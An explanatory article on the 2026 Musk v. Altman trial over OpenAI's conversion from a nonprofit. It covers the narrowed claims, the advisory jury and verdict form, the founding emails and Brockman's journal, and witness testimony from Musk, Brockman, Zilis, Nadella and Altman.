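# The 2026 trial in Musk v. Altman

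## The dispute, the claims and how the trial was set up

On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury in Oakland, California, unanimously found that Elon Musk had waited too long to sue OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over its change from a nonprofit laboratory into a commercial company. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the case the same day, so nobody ruled on whether OpenAI's leaders had broken their founding promises.

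Musk, who runs Tesla and co-founded OpenAI, brought *Musk v. Altman* against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman. He later added Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. He complained that he had given money to a charity, and that the people in charge of it had used it to build a business and grown rich. All the defendants denied wrongdoing and called the claims baseless harassment, according to Fortune (2026). Musk had a commercial interest in the outcome, since he had started a rival AI company, xAI, in March 2023.

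The parties agree on most of the dates. Judge Gonzalez Rogers set out the corporate history up to September 2025 as undisputed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), her ruling on whether the case needed a trial at all. With the lawsuits and the later restructuring added, the sequence runs:

- December 2015: Musk, Altman, Brockman and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever found OpenAI, Inc., a nonprofit. Musk and Altman become its co-chairs.
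- 20 February 2018: Musk resigns from the board. He keeps paying for OpenAI's office space until September 2020.
- 11 March 2019: OpenAI announces a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, with a ceiling on what investors can earn. The nonprofit then moves its employees and nearly all its intellectual property into it.
- July 2019: Microsoft agrees to invest $1 billion in the for-profit. It commits another $2 billion in March 2021, $10 billion in January 2023 and $750 million in late 2024.
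- 29 February 2024: Musk sues in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court.
- 5 August 2024: Musk sues in federal court. His amended complaint of 14 November adds Microsoft.
- October 2025: OpenAI turns the for-profit into OpenAI Group PBC.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) has to consider its mission as well as its shareholders. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the new company and Microsoft received 27 percent. OpenAI had earlier planned to end the nonprofit board's control of the business but dropped that plan in May 2025. Musk's lawyers dismissed the revised plan as a "cosmetic restructuring" (Law360, *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit*).

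The attorneys general of California and Delaware looked into the restructuring and did not object, but the jury never learned this. Judge Gonzalez Rogers's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) let OpenAI's witnesses mention that talks with the two offices took place but barred them from describing the result. Neither side had called anyone from those offices, so no one could have cross-examined the officials.

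### From twenty-six claims to three

The amended complaint of November 2024 contained twenty-six claims. xAI and the former OpenAI board member Shivon Zilis had joined Musk as plaintiffs, and many of their allegations had little to do with charity. For instance, they alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft had violated antitrust law by pressing investors not to fund competitors.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers began narrowing the case in March 2025 with her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), in which she refused Musk's request to freeze OpenAI's conversion until trial. In the same ruling, she dismissed a claim that Microsoft and OpenAI had unlawfully shared board members, because the two people concerned had left their posts months before Musk raised it. A self-dealing claim failed because neither Musk nor Zilis was still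 a member of the nonprofit. She called Musk's prospects on the charitable trust claim a toss-up, because she found the early emails "highly suggestive" but no gift document with terms existed, and she offered him an early trial on that claim.

In April 2025 the judge separated the core claims from the antitrust and unfair-competition claims, which she left for later litigation along with OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk. In her 1 May ruling on the contract claims, reproduced in part by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), she noted that both sides agreed no single document was a contract, and she did not accept that a series of emails from 2015 to 2019 together formed one. She let Musk proceed on the alternative theory of an implied contract, which is an agreement shown by people's conduct. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Dodge Musk's Fraud Claims in Restructuring Suit* (2025) reports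 that she also dismissed claims of false advertising and breach of fiduciary duty but kept the fraud claims. Musk included a false-advertising claim in his next complaint, and it was also left for later litigation.

After the judge ordered Musk to narrow his theories, he dropped his implied contract claim on 9 October 2025 and chose to pursue unjust enrichment instead. This also ended his claim that Microsoft had interfered with the contract, because he no longer alleged that there was one.

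By January 2026 OpenAI was asking for judgment without a trial. It argued that a donor has no right to enforce a charitable trust, a job that traditionally belongs to the state attorney general. Judge Gonzalez Rogers held that California law also allows a suit by the settlor, the person whose gift creates the trust. OpenAI then pointed out that Musk's money had reached it through a sponsoring charity (YC.org) and donor-advised funds. A donor to such a fund takes an immediate tax deduction, gives up ownership of the money and keeps only a right to recommend who receives it. The judge thought that denying these donors standing to sue because they gave through intermediaries would leave a large share of charitable trusts unenforceable.

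Two factual disputes remained. Musk testified that he donated on condition that OpenAI stay nonprofit and open source, while OpenAI said his gifts were general support. The parties also disagreed about when he should have realised what was happening. At this stage a judge has to read the evidence in favour of the party resisting judgment, so her refusal meant only that a reasonable jury could go either way.

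The judge narrowed the case against Microsoft to aiding and abetting. She ruled out a separate unjust enrichment claim because Musk had not shown that Microsoft took any benefit directly from him.

The fraud and constructive fraud claims survived that ruling, but Musk voluntarily dropped them just before trial, on 24–25 April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v. Altman et al*, and the judge approved. He probably did so because fraud would have been harder to prove than the remaining claims, none of which required an intent to deceive. He would have had to show that Altman and Brockman made assurances they knew to be false, intending to deceive him, and that he reasonably relied on them. His deposition made reliance harder to prove, because he had said he already suspected in 2017 that he was being "swindled".

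### What Musk had to prove

The judge gave the jurors seventeen pages of instructions. *In the hands of humans*, Piedmont Exedra's courtroom analysis from the last week of the trial, summarizes them.

To prove breach of charitable trust, Musk had to show that a trust existed and that the defendants breached it. A gift can create a trust if it is for a specific purpose, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. The judge contrasted a gift to a hospital for research on a particular disease with a gift to the hospital generally. This test is slightly harder to meet than the one implied by her January ruling, which relied on a legal treatise that treated a gift "to support medical research" as specific enough, even for a research hospital. Musk said his purpose was the safe, open-source development of AI for humanity's benefit and not for anyone's enrichment. That is close to the nonprofit's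 own statement of its mission, which made it easy for OpenAI to describe the gift as ordinary support.

To win on unjust enrichment, Musk had to prove that the defendants received a benefit and unjustly kept it at his expense. He based the claim on quasi-contract, in which a court treats the parties as if they had an agreement because one of them obtained a benefit, for example by requesting it or by fraud. The claim did not require a trust, so it could still succeed if the jurors thought his gifts were too general to create one, but it had a shorter deadline for suing.

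To win his claim against Microsoft, Musk had to prove that OpenAI's leaders had committed a breach and that Microsoft knew of it and gave substantial help. The District Court's January order required actual knowledge of the specific wrong. A general suspicion was not enough, though Musk could use circumstantial evidence to prove knowledge.

### The money and the other remedies

Musk asked that the defendants hand over their wrongful gains to the nonprofit, that Altman and Brockman lose their positions, and that OpenAI return to a purely nonprofit structure. Particle.news' *Musk v. OpenAI Heads to Trial After Judge Narrows Case* put the money at up to $134 billion. Musk did not ask for any award to go to the nonprofit instead of himself until April 2026, weeks before trial, and OpenAI complained to the judge of a "legal ambush".

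The $134 billion came from C. Paul Wazzan, Musk's damages expert, as stated in Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Wazzan credited Musk's contributions with fifty to seventy-five percent of OpenAI's value, then used that share to calculate the wrongful gains of OpenAI and Microsoft. A range of percentages produces a range of sums, which is one reason press totals for the same case differ. He based the share on four things:

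- Musk's portion of the money OpenAI received before he left in 2018
- the stake proposed for Musk in a draft ownership table that the founders drew up in 2017
- Musk's current stake in xAI
- his non-financial help

The third measure, Musk's stake in a company he started in 2023, is weak evidence of what he contributed to a different company in 2016. The defendants accused Wazzan of picking convenient factors, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers answered that this affected how much weight his testimony deserved. She let him testify without endorsing his number, which was about 3,500 times what Musk had given.

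Accounts also differ on the size of the gift. In March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California referred to Musk's "undisputed $44+ million donations". By January 2026, with payment records in evidence, the judge put the total at about $38 million. This figure is better supported, and Musk's side used it at trial. It includes $12.7 million for office space. The other roughly $25 million was mostly quarterly payments of $5 million in 2016 and 2017.

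### An advisory jury and a trial in two parts

*Pretrial Order No. 1* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), dated 16 March, provided for nine jurors and no alternates. Musk and the OpenAI defendants each had 24 hours to present their case on liability, and Microsoft had eight. Judge Gonzalez Rogers said she would "not bifurcate the trial".

A month later the judge proposed splitting the trial into liability and remedies phases. Musk, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on 16 April to the split and to an advisory jury, according to *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury* (Berg, 2026). She ordered the split the next day, a reversal noted in *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (Daily Journal, 2026). In the liability phase, the jury would advise her on whether Musk had proved his claims and brought them in time. If he had, she alone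 would decide the remedies in the second phase.

The jury was probably advisory because Musk was by then seeking disgorgement, the surrender of wrongful gains, on every claim. Litigants in American federal courts have a right to a binding jury when they sue for ordinary damages, but not in equitable matters such as disgorgement or enforcing a trust. A judge may still seat a jury for advice in those matters. The parties' consent would in any case have been enough to make the jury advisory. The judge had said she would probably follow the jury's advice.

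The judge seated nine jurors on 27 April from a pool of forty. Bloomberg's *Musk v. Altman Jurors ‘Rose Up to the Plate,’ Judge Seats Nine* (2026) quotes her as saying of Musk, "The reality is that people don't like him." She added that many people disliked Altman too. She dismissed one candidate who said he could not put his feelings about Musk aside.

The judge's evidence rulings kept the trial focused on the charity rather than the dangers of AI. She let Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and Musk's expert on AI safety, testify that the technology carries substantial risks and that companies have strong incentives to pursue it anyway. She excluded his opinion that the risks might be catastrophic because it relied on other people's estimates of the chance of human extinction. She also let OpenAI question Musk about xAI because his financial motives were relevant to his credibility.

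### The verdict form

The verdict form had eight questions, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026), and the jurors had to decide whether Musk had sued in time before they considered the substance of a claim. The cut-off date depended on the claim and on when Musk had sued each defendant. If he knew, or should have known, before that date that he had a claim, he had sued too late.

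| Claim | Defendants | Time limit | Cut-off date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Altman, Brockman, the nonprofit | Three years | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | Altman, Brockman, the nonprofit, the for-profit | Two years | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting | Microsoft | Three years | 14 November 2021 |

From the account of the form by Chakraborty, in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, the jurors' path through it ran roughly like this:

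- Question 1: did the statute of limitations bar the charitable trust claim? After a yes, the jurors skipped to Question 3.
- Question 2: if not, had Musk proved that claim against Altman, Brockman or the nonprofit?
- Question 3: did the statute of limitations bar the unjust enrichment claim? If the answers to Questions 1 and 3 were both yes, the jurors stopped and signed the form.
- Question 4: if not, had Musk proved unjust enrichment against those three or the for-profit?
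- Questions 5 to 8: these covered the aiding and abetting claim against Microsoft and two further defences. One was laches, an unreasonable delay in suing that harms the defendant. The other was unclean hands, misconduct by Musk in the same matter that would make relief unfair.

The stopping rule also covered Microsoft, but with a cut-off date of November 2021 instead of August 2021. This makes some sense, because if Musk knew enough to sue OpenAI's leaders before August, he also knew of the alleged breach before November, though he could have known about the breach without knowing who helped with it. Two yes answers were therefore enough to end the whole case, and the jury gave both.

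## What the founding papers and private messages showed

The jurors decided the case on the filing deadlines, so they never answered Question 2, whether Musk had proved a breach of charitable trust. Most of the documents in evidence concerned that question. They help him more in showing a breach than in showing that his donations came with their own terms.

### The certificate and the founding emails

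OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, filed in Delaware in December 2015, gave the nonprofit's purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology. It said the nonprofit would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable" and did not exist for anyone's private gain. A longer extract in Musk's complaint, which HackerNoon republished, shows that the certificate also "irrevocably dedicated" the nonprofit's property to these purposes and barred its income and assets from going to directors, officers or any private person.

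Musk's lawyers treated these clauses as the terms of his gift. OpenAI (2025), in its motion for judgment without a trial, replied that every donor to a charity gives subject to its certificate, so the certificate cannot be a special promise to one of them. OpenAI's lawyers acknowledged limits on how it could spend the money, citing a California case in which the court held that a purely charitable corporation holds all its assets in trust for its stated purposes. On this view, the attorney general could enforce OpenAI's duty, but Musk could not.

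Musk's side answered that the rule about general-purpose gifts covers donations from the public, not from a founder. Judge Gonzalez Rogers called that argument novel and unsupported, but did not need to decide it. The argument has some intuitive appeal, because Musk wrote much of the text announcing OpenAI's mission, and a founder who funds an organization and drafts its mission may well see that mission as a condition of his donations.

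The promises in the certificate also differ in strength. "Seek to" and "when applicable" give the nonprofit's board a lot of discretion over what to publish, while the ban on private gain is unqualified. In April 2020, after Musk had made all his quarterly payments, OpenAI amended the certificate. The purpose became ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people, benefits all of humanity, and "open source" became "distribute". A charity can amend its own certificate but cannot change a donor's terms on its own, so it mattered whether Musk had attached terms to his donations or had only the certificate to rely on.

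The change is easy to miss in press coverage. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, a catalogue of the trial exhibits for the news site The Verge, gives wording that matches the 2020 version but dates it to 2015.

The same catalogue covers the founding emails. In June 2015 Altman proposed a laboratory whose technology "would be owned by the foundation", with safety as a "first-class requirement". Musk replied, "Agree on all." When Altman suggested in October that Musk commit $100 million, Musk wanted to discuss governance first because he did not want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction". In November he described an independent nonprofit that would put any surplus revenue into its reserves.

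These emails are Musk's best evidence that a trust existed. They date from before he gave anything, and they show that he cared about how the founders would run OpenAI. But none of them made a payment conditional on OpenAI staying a nonprofit. On 20 November 2015, three weeks before the launch, he told Altman it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" (a C corp is an ordinary American company). In December 2016, while he was paying $5 million a quarter, he wrote to colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that choosing a nonprofit might have been a mistake. These remarks fit badly with the idea that nonprofit status was a fixed condition of his money, although a person can regret a choice and still hold others to it.

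### The donation records

The payment records contain no written restriction. Musk's agreements with YC.org and the sponsors of his donor-advised funds described his contributions as unconditional and irrevocable, and OpenAI said those organizations attached no conditions when they passed the money on. OpenAI's tax filings and audited accounts reported no restricted donations from them. According to OpenAI, Musk had access to the filings and never objected. OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption disclosed no agreement with him.

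The tax filings are weaker evidence than they look. Under Internal Revenue Service instructions, a donor's condition counts as a restriction only if it is more specific than the broad limits in the charity's own articles. Musk's alleged conditions, that OpenAI stay nonprofit and open source, were largely in its articles already. An accountant could therefore have reported no restrictions even if Musk had privately insisted on both.

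OpenAI's motion includes an example of a gift with a clear purpose. Musk gave OpenAI four Tesla cars and named the four employees who should get them, and they did. Nobody has produced a comparable instruction for the $38 million. At a hearing in February 2025, the judge asked why Musk had handed over tens of millions of dollars without a written contract. His lawyer, Marc Toberoff, answered that the relationship with Altman was "built on trust" (Fortune, 2025). That is a believable explanation, but without a contract Musk had to prove the terms from emails and his own memory.

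In August 2017 Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's family office, told Musk he had held back the latest $5 million, and Musk told him to keep holding it. The assurances about nonprofit status that Musk later complained of came in September 2017 and afterwards, so they cannot have persuaded him to make the quarterly gifts. They could have influenced only his later contributions, which were mostly office rent.

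### The 2017 fight over control

In the summer of 2017 the founders concluded that they needed far more money, because their work on the video game Dota 2 had convinced them that progress depended on computing power. Sutskever told Musk that spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially each year, though he believed less than $10 billion of hardware would ultimately be enough to build AGI.

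Messages that OpenAI (2024) published show Musk becoming more open to a for-profit structure. On 13 July Brockman told Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, that Musk thought a nonprofit had been the right structure early on but "may not be the right one now". On 11 August OpenAI's software beat top human players at Dota, and Musk called this "the triggering event" for the next step.

Musk's lawyers, citing notes from a September call, quoted him as wanting OpenAI to remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed the rest of the sentence, in which he asked how to "transition from non-profit" to a "B-corp or C-corp or something". The founders used "B-corp" to mean a public benefit corporation. Musk added that the nonprofit should still exist "in some form". OpenAI has the stronger case here, because the lawyers' excerpt left out that he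 was describing a move away from a pure nonprofit.

Musk texted Zilis and others that they should get going on "the OpenAI B Corp", and on 15 September Birchall registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. In a draft ownership table from Brockman and Sutskever, Musk held 51.2 percent, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever held about 11 percent each, and the rest was for employees. Field's description of the table includes no share for the nonprofit.

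The talks broke down over control. Musk wanted to appoint four directors against three for the other founders, and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control". He expected this to change quickly as the board grew to twelve or sixteen people, leaving him with about 25 percent of the influence. OpenAI later summarized his position as a demand for absolute control, omitting his expectation that his control would shrink. But Brockman and Sutskever did not trust that it would. On 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They also asked Altman why the CEO title mattered so much to him, and admitted that the prospect of financial returns had kept them from pressing the issue of control earlier.

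Musk answered nine minutes later, telling the others to either "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure", and Zilis told Musk that Brockman also wanted to continue with it.

Musk's lawyers treated this exchange as proof that he had told his co-founders what his money was for and that they had agreed. In its motion, OpenAI dismissed the replies as "expressions of present feeling". The wording favours OpenAI, since being enthusiastic about something is not a promise to keep it. Musk's demand also weakens his case a little. If his earlier gifts already bound OpenAI to stay a nonprofit, it is odd that he had to ask for a commitment, and odder that he was still asking in October. According to OpenAI, he then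 wanted two more board seats, a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for a time, and an agreement not to poach staff. They never accepted these terms.

The email does help Musk in another way, because it shows he was willing for the others to start a company, but somewhere else and without the charity he had paid for. He argued nearly the same thing at trial.

OpenAI emphasized Musk's interest in a for-profit, which is fair evidence of what he believed in 2016 but weak evidence that he consented to the later company. He discussed one structure, in which he would hold the majority, and the negotiations failed. His interest in that structure does not show that he agreed to a different one. The 2019 structure left the nonprofit in charge, which is arguably closer to the charity's purpose than a company Musk controlled. But nearly all the nonprofit's staff and intellectual property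 went into the new company, and nobody has produced a 2017 document in which Musk approved that transfer.

### Brockman's journal

The most damaging documents for OpenAI were notes that Brockman typed for himself, which Musk's side calls a diary. In September 2017 he wrote that this was their only chance "to get out from Elon", and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" On 6 November, after talking with Sutskever, he concluded that "we truly want the b-corp". He added that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a B-corp three months later, "then it was a lie". He thought converting without Musk would amount to stealing the nonprofit from him and be "pretty morally bankrupt". A few days later he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

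OpenAI published longer extracts and gave a more innocent explanation. It said that Brockman and Sutskever were considering Musk's demand that they commit to the nonprofit on his terms, that the line about a lie was a reason not to make a promise they might break, and that they did not make it. In the next line, Brockman drafted something more honest to tell Musk, which was that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. The same entry ranks a B-corp as their first option, a well-funded nonprofit second and quitting third.

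This context changes the meaning of the "lie" passage, which in full is mostly Brockman telling himself not to deceive someone. It has less effect on another line, in which Brockman predicted that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting the for-profit without him. OpenAI says the preference was no secret, but Brockman evidently expected Musk to feel deceived and thought he would have reason to. According to Brockman's notes, they told Musk that month that they wanted more results and more fundraising "in the non-profit". That may have been true, but it left out their preference for a for-profit without him.

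In the 6 November notes, Altman would like Musk to stay on the board, and he tells the other two that if they will not be happy with the nonprofit, "let's figure out the b-corp". Less than seven weeks earlier, he had said he was enthusiastic about the nonprofit. This suggests that his enthusiasm was shallow, though he may have meant it in September and then changed his mind.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California thought a jury could read Brockman's journal notes as showing an intent to deceive. But before trial, Musk dropped his fraud claims, for which intent mattered most. On the trust claim, Brockman's thoughts in November 2017 cannot show what terms Musk attached to money he gave in 2016. Musk's large quarterly payments had already stopped by the time Brockman wrote the notes. Brunson, a law professor, told Fortune that a donor who dislikes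 what a charity later does can generally only stop giving, unless someone lied to him when he gave.

### The proposal to join Tesla

In early 2018 the founders were still looking for money. They considered selling a cryptocurrency to the public, an idea that OpenAI says Musk supported at first. On 31 January Musk rejected it and wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied that day that they should "try our best to remain a non-profit" to keep the moral high ground, and also that he had found some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments".

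The best-known line from this period is that OpenAI should attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow". Andrej Karpathy, a researcher Musk had hired from OpenAI to work at Tesla, wrote it, although the court's order attributes the idea to Musk. Musk forwarded Karpathy's note to Brockman and Sutskever, told them Karpathy was right, and called Tesla the only path that could hope to compete with Google. They declined, and Musk left the board in February. He texted Zilis that he would try to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla.

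In closing arguments, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy said Musk's attorneys had not mentioned the Tesla plan because it "hurts his ego and his case", Courthouse News reported. The plan does hurt his case, because Musk has difficulty arguing that OpenAI's technology had to stay out of commercial hands after he proposed tying it to a car company. Tesla has to answer to shareholders who want a return, a conflict Brockman and Sutskever had raised with him in September 2017. But since the others turned the plan down, it is weak evidence of whether the defendants broke a trust, if there was one.

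### The arguments about breach

If Musk's gifts did carry terms, his lawyers had four main complaints, with documents behind most of them:

- **Commercial conversion.** Besides the transfer of staff and technology to the for-profit, Musk's side had restructuring plans that Altman shared with Microsoft in February 2022. One aim was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control".
- **Private gain.** Early investors and employees could share returns up to a ceiling "north of $250 billion" before the nonprofit received the remainder. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, reminded the jury that Brockman had pledged $100,000 to the nonprofit and never paid it, while his stake in the company is now worth $30 billion, according to Local News Matters.
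- **Closed technology.** The 2019 agreement gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to sell one model for a year, during which OpenAI could not release it as open source.
- **Safety.** Molo argued that the company had failed to put safety first. The written promise here is thin, since it rests mainly on Altman's "first-class requirement" email and plans for the board to approve risky releases.

In a March 2018 email, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He could not imagine they had funded an open effort so that it could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott was guessing about the donors' wishes, so his email is poor evidence of any terms attached to their donations, but he had no reason to help Musk.

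OpenAI's main defence on breach was that the mission needed capital. It announced $1 billion in commitments in 2015 but received about $133 million in donations from 2016 to 2020. Microsoft alone had put in $13 billion by 2023. Musk agreed that OpenAI needed billions. Brockman's notes from November 2017 record Musk predicting that donors would "run to the hills" at the sight of a $10 billion target, and in December 2018 Musk told the others they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI's evidence that it needed outside investors is strong, but that need does not explain why Brockman's share had to be worth $30 billion, or why the nonprofit had to wait for returns to reach such a high cap.

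OpenAI also pointed out that the nonprofit still controls the company and holds a stake that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion in January 2026. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the company's board may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when it decides safety and security questions. It is less clear how independent the nonprofit's control is in practice. *The jury leaves us hanging* (Local News Matters) reports that the two boards are identical except for one person, and its reporter thought the nonprofit was unlikely ever to overrule the company.

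In response to the $130 billion, Molo told the jury that a man who robs a bank of $1 million cannot defend himself by saying he left $100 million behind. He also said the foundation had hired its first employees only a month before trial and now mostly made grants instead of doing research. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reports both remarks. Molo was right that a large remaining stake does not excuse a breach, but his comparison assumes that a breach occurred, and most of the money arrived after the alleged breach, from investors who wanted a return. A better question would have been whether the nonprofit got a fair price for what it gave up, but the founding papers cannot show whether it did.

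Eddy told the jurors that Musk wanted permanent "strings" on old donations, and that no evidence showed any restriction or any commitment to stay a nonprofit. She called him a witness "whom no document and no other witness corroborates". That went too far, because the founding emails and the September 2017 exchange support his claim that he cared about nonprofit control and told the others so. Brockman's notes also support his suspicion that they wanted something else. But she was right that he had no document showing that he attached a condition when he gave the money.

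## What the witnesses said under oath

More than twenty witnesses testified between 28 April and 13 May 2026. Their memories mattered because no document set out the conditions Musk said he had attached to his gifts. In the second week, Judge Gonzalez Rogers said the trial came down to "who the jurors are going to believe", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026).

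Sworn testimony can fill gaps that emails leave, and opposing lawyers can test it against documents and earlier depositions. But most of the people who took part in the 2017 talks stood to gain or lose money or reputation from the result, and some of the events they described were almost eleven years old. The public audio feed started only on 4 May, according to *Musk v. Altman trial* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Musk had left the stand by then, so press accounts of his exact words come from reporters' notes.

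### Musk and Birchall on the donations

Musk testified first, from 28 to 30 April. His lawyers needed him to show that he gave money for a specific purpose and that the other founders knew it. He told the jurors that it was "not ok to steal a charity" and that he could have started OpenAI as an ordinary company but chose a nonprofit. Piedmont Exedra reported that he also described recruiting engineers and teaching Altman and Brockman how to build a company, and said that without him "there is no OpenAI". Brockman later agreed that Musk had helped with recruitment and given OpenAI credibility.

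Under questioning by William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, Musk said he had no objection to a for-profit subsidiary as long as it served the nonprofit. He complained that the subsidiary had become the "main event". The next day, according to Piedmont Exedra, Musk said the 2019 and 2021 investments had not troubled him because the investors' returns were capped, though he added that a high enough cap would amount to no limit.

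These answers made Musk's case harder. Before trial he had testified that OpenAI had to stay nonprofit and open source, which is at least a clear condition. A condition that allows a for-profit arm, as long as it does not grow too big or pay investors too much, is a matter of degree. It is hard to believe the founders agreed on such a limit without anyone writing it down.

Savitt also kept comparing Musk's answers with his deposition and suggesting that his answers had changed. Musk accused Savitt of asking questions designed to "trick" him.

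Birchall followed on 30 April and took the jurors through a summary of about sixty donations, according to The Verge's live coverage (Lopatto and Robertson, 2026). One record showed that the four Teslas Musk gave away were a donation to OpenAI. Musk had testified otherwise that same day, although both sides had already agreed on this. The error was small, but Musk's case depended on his memory of his own gifts.

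### Brockman and Zilis on the 2017 talks

Musk's lawyers called Brockman on 4 May to show, mainly from his journal, that he had wanted to get rich and had misled Musk. Brockman said the entries were private expressions of frustration rather than a plan. The lawyers asked why someone who had once wondered how to reach $1 billion had not given the other $29 billion of his stake back to the nonprofit. He answered that the mission had always come first and that OpenAI had built "the most well-resourced nonprofit in history", according to Wang's *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

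Calling Brockman had a drawback for Musk, because it let Eddy question her own client at length in the middle of Musk's case. On 5 May Brockman testified that Musk would accept a for-profit only if he controlled it and held a far larger stake than the others. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported Brockman's claim that Musk wanted the larger stake partly to pay for a colony on Mars. Brockman said that at a meeting in August 2017, Musk stormed around the table and Brockman thought Musk might hit him. He also denied ever promising Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit or not create a for-profit subsidiary.

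Brockman said Musk stopped his quarterly donations to put pressure on the others. Altman later said Musk stopped them after he did not get his way. The payment records fit Brockman's version better, since Birchall was holding back the money in August 2017, before the talks collapsed in late September.

Shivon Zilis, who testified on 6 May, had ties to both sides. She had advised OpenAI almost from the start, carried messages between Musk and the other founders in 2017, and worked at three of Musk's companies. She and Musk have four children. After Musk left OpenAI, she asked him whether to stay "close and friendly" with the others to keep information flowing, and he said yes. She sat on OpenAI's board from 2020 to 2023, and did not tell Altman and Brockman that Musk was the father of her twins until July 2022, when a news outlet was about to report it. She testified that she did not discuss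 her work at OpenAI with Musk after she joined the board.

On cross-examination, Zilis admitted that she knew of no promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit or to avoid a for-profit subsidiary. She had also voted for Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which Musk now describes as the moment the others stole the charity. Her testimony hurt Musk more than Brockman's did, because she had personal reasons to help him. She had been his co-plaintiff until she asked to leave the case before trial, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Musk could have received a promise without her knowing, but he relied on her to tell him what the others were thinking.

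### Microsoft and the price the nonprofit received

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified on 11 May that Musk had never told him Microsoft's investments violated any commitment. The aiding and abetting claim required actual knowledge of a breach, so Microsoft needed Nadella to show that it had made a risky commercial investment without that knowledge. His testimony helped, although Musk had complained publicly in 2020 that Microsoft had captured OpenAI.

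Musk's lawyers used their questions to show how much Microsoft had gained. It had obtained an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, a say in major decisions and the right to place twenty of its employees at OpenAI. The early agreements gave Microsoft no rights to technology developed after OpenAI reached AGI. The 2025 restructuring added those rights and removed the cap on Microsoft's returns, Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported. Nadella acknowledged that Microsoft now owns more of the company than the nonprofit does, and said this was the reward for taking a risk.

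Two days later Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, and its head of corporate development said their teams had checked before investing and found no agreement with Musk about a for-profit subsidiary. Scott's 2018 email about OpenAI's donors shows that Microsoft had considered that donors might object, but it doesn't show that Microsoft knew of a breach.

Musk used an expert witness, David Schizer, to argue that the nonprofit had not got a fair price for what it gave up. Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified on 7 May that in 2023 and again in 2025 the nonprofit had handed significant value to others without properly assessing what it got in return. OpenAI's lawyer pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was worth an estimated $200 billion and asked what part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer answered that the nonprofit could have had more money with a more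 careful board, according to Local News Matters.

OpenAI answered with three experts of its own on 13 May, whose evidence Piedmont Exedra summarized:

- John Coates of Harvard Law School said that some of Schizer's opinions had no numerical analysis behind them.
- Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer, found that 92 of the 100 largest American charities have for-profit subsidiaries, and that most of the charities he examined had less control over theirs than OpenAI's nonprofit has.
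- Louis Dudney, a forensic accountant, traced Musk's donations and concluded that OpenAI spent all of them on its mission.

Coates made a good objection. Schizer could say the board had not checked the price properly, but without a valuation he could not show the price was too low. Hemel's figures were less useful, because Musk had already said he could accept a subsidiary. Dudney answered a charge that OpenAI had misspent the donations, but Musk's main complaint was about what happened later to the staff and technology those donations had helped pay for.

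### Altman's account

Altman took the stand on 12 May and tried to persuade the jurors that Musk was suing because he had failed to get control. He said Musk had promised in 2017 that his control of the proposed company would be temporary but would not sign a contract saying so. Altman testified that when the others asked what would happen if Musk died, Musk said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Like Brockman, Altman denied that anyone had promised Musk there would be no for-profit. Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024, had testified the day before that Musk did not object to a for-profit but insisted on control and most of the shares.

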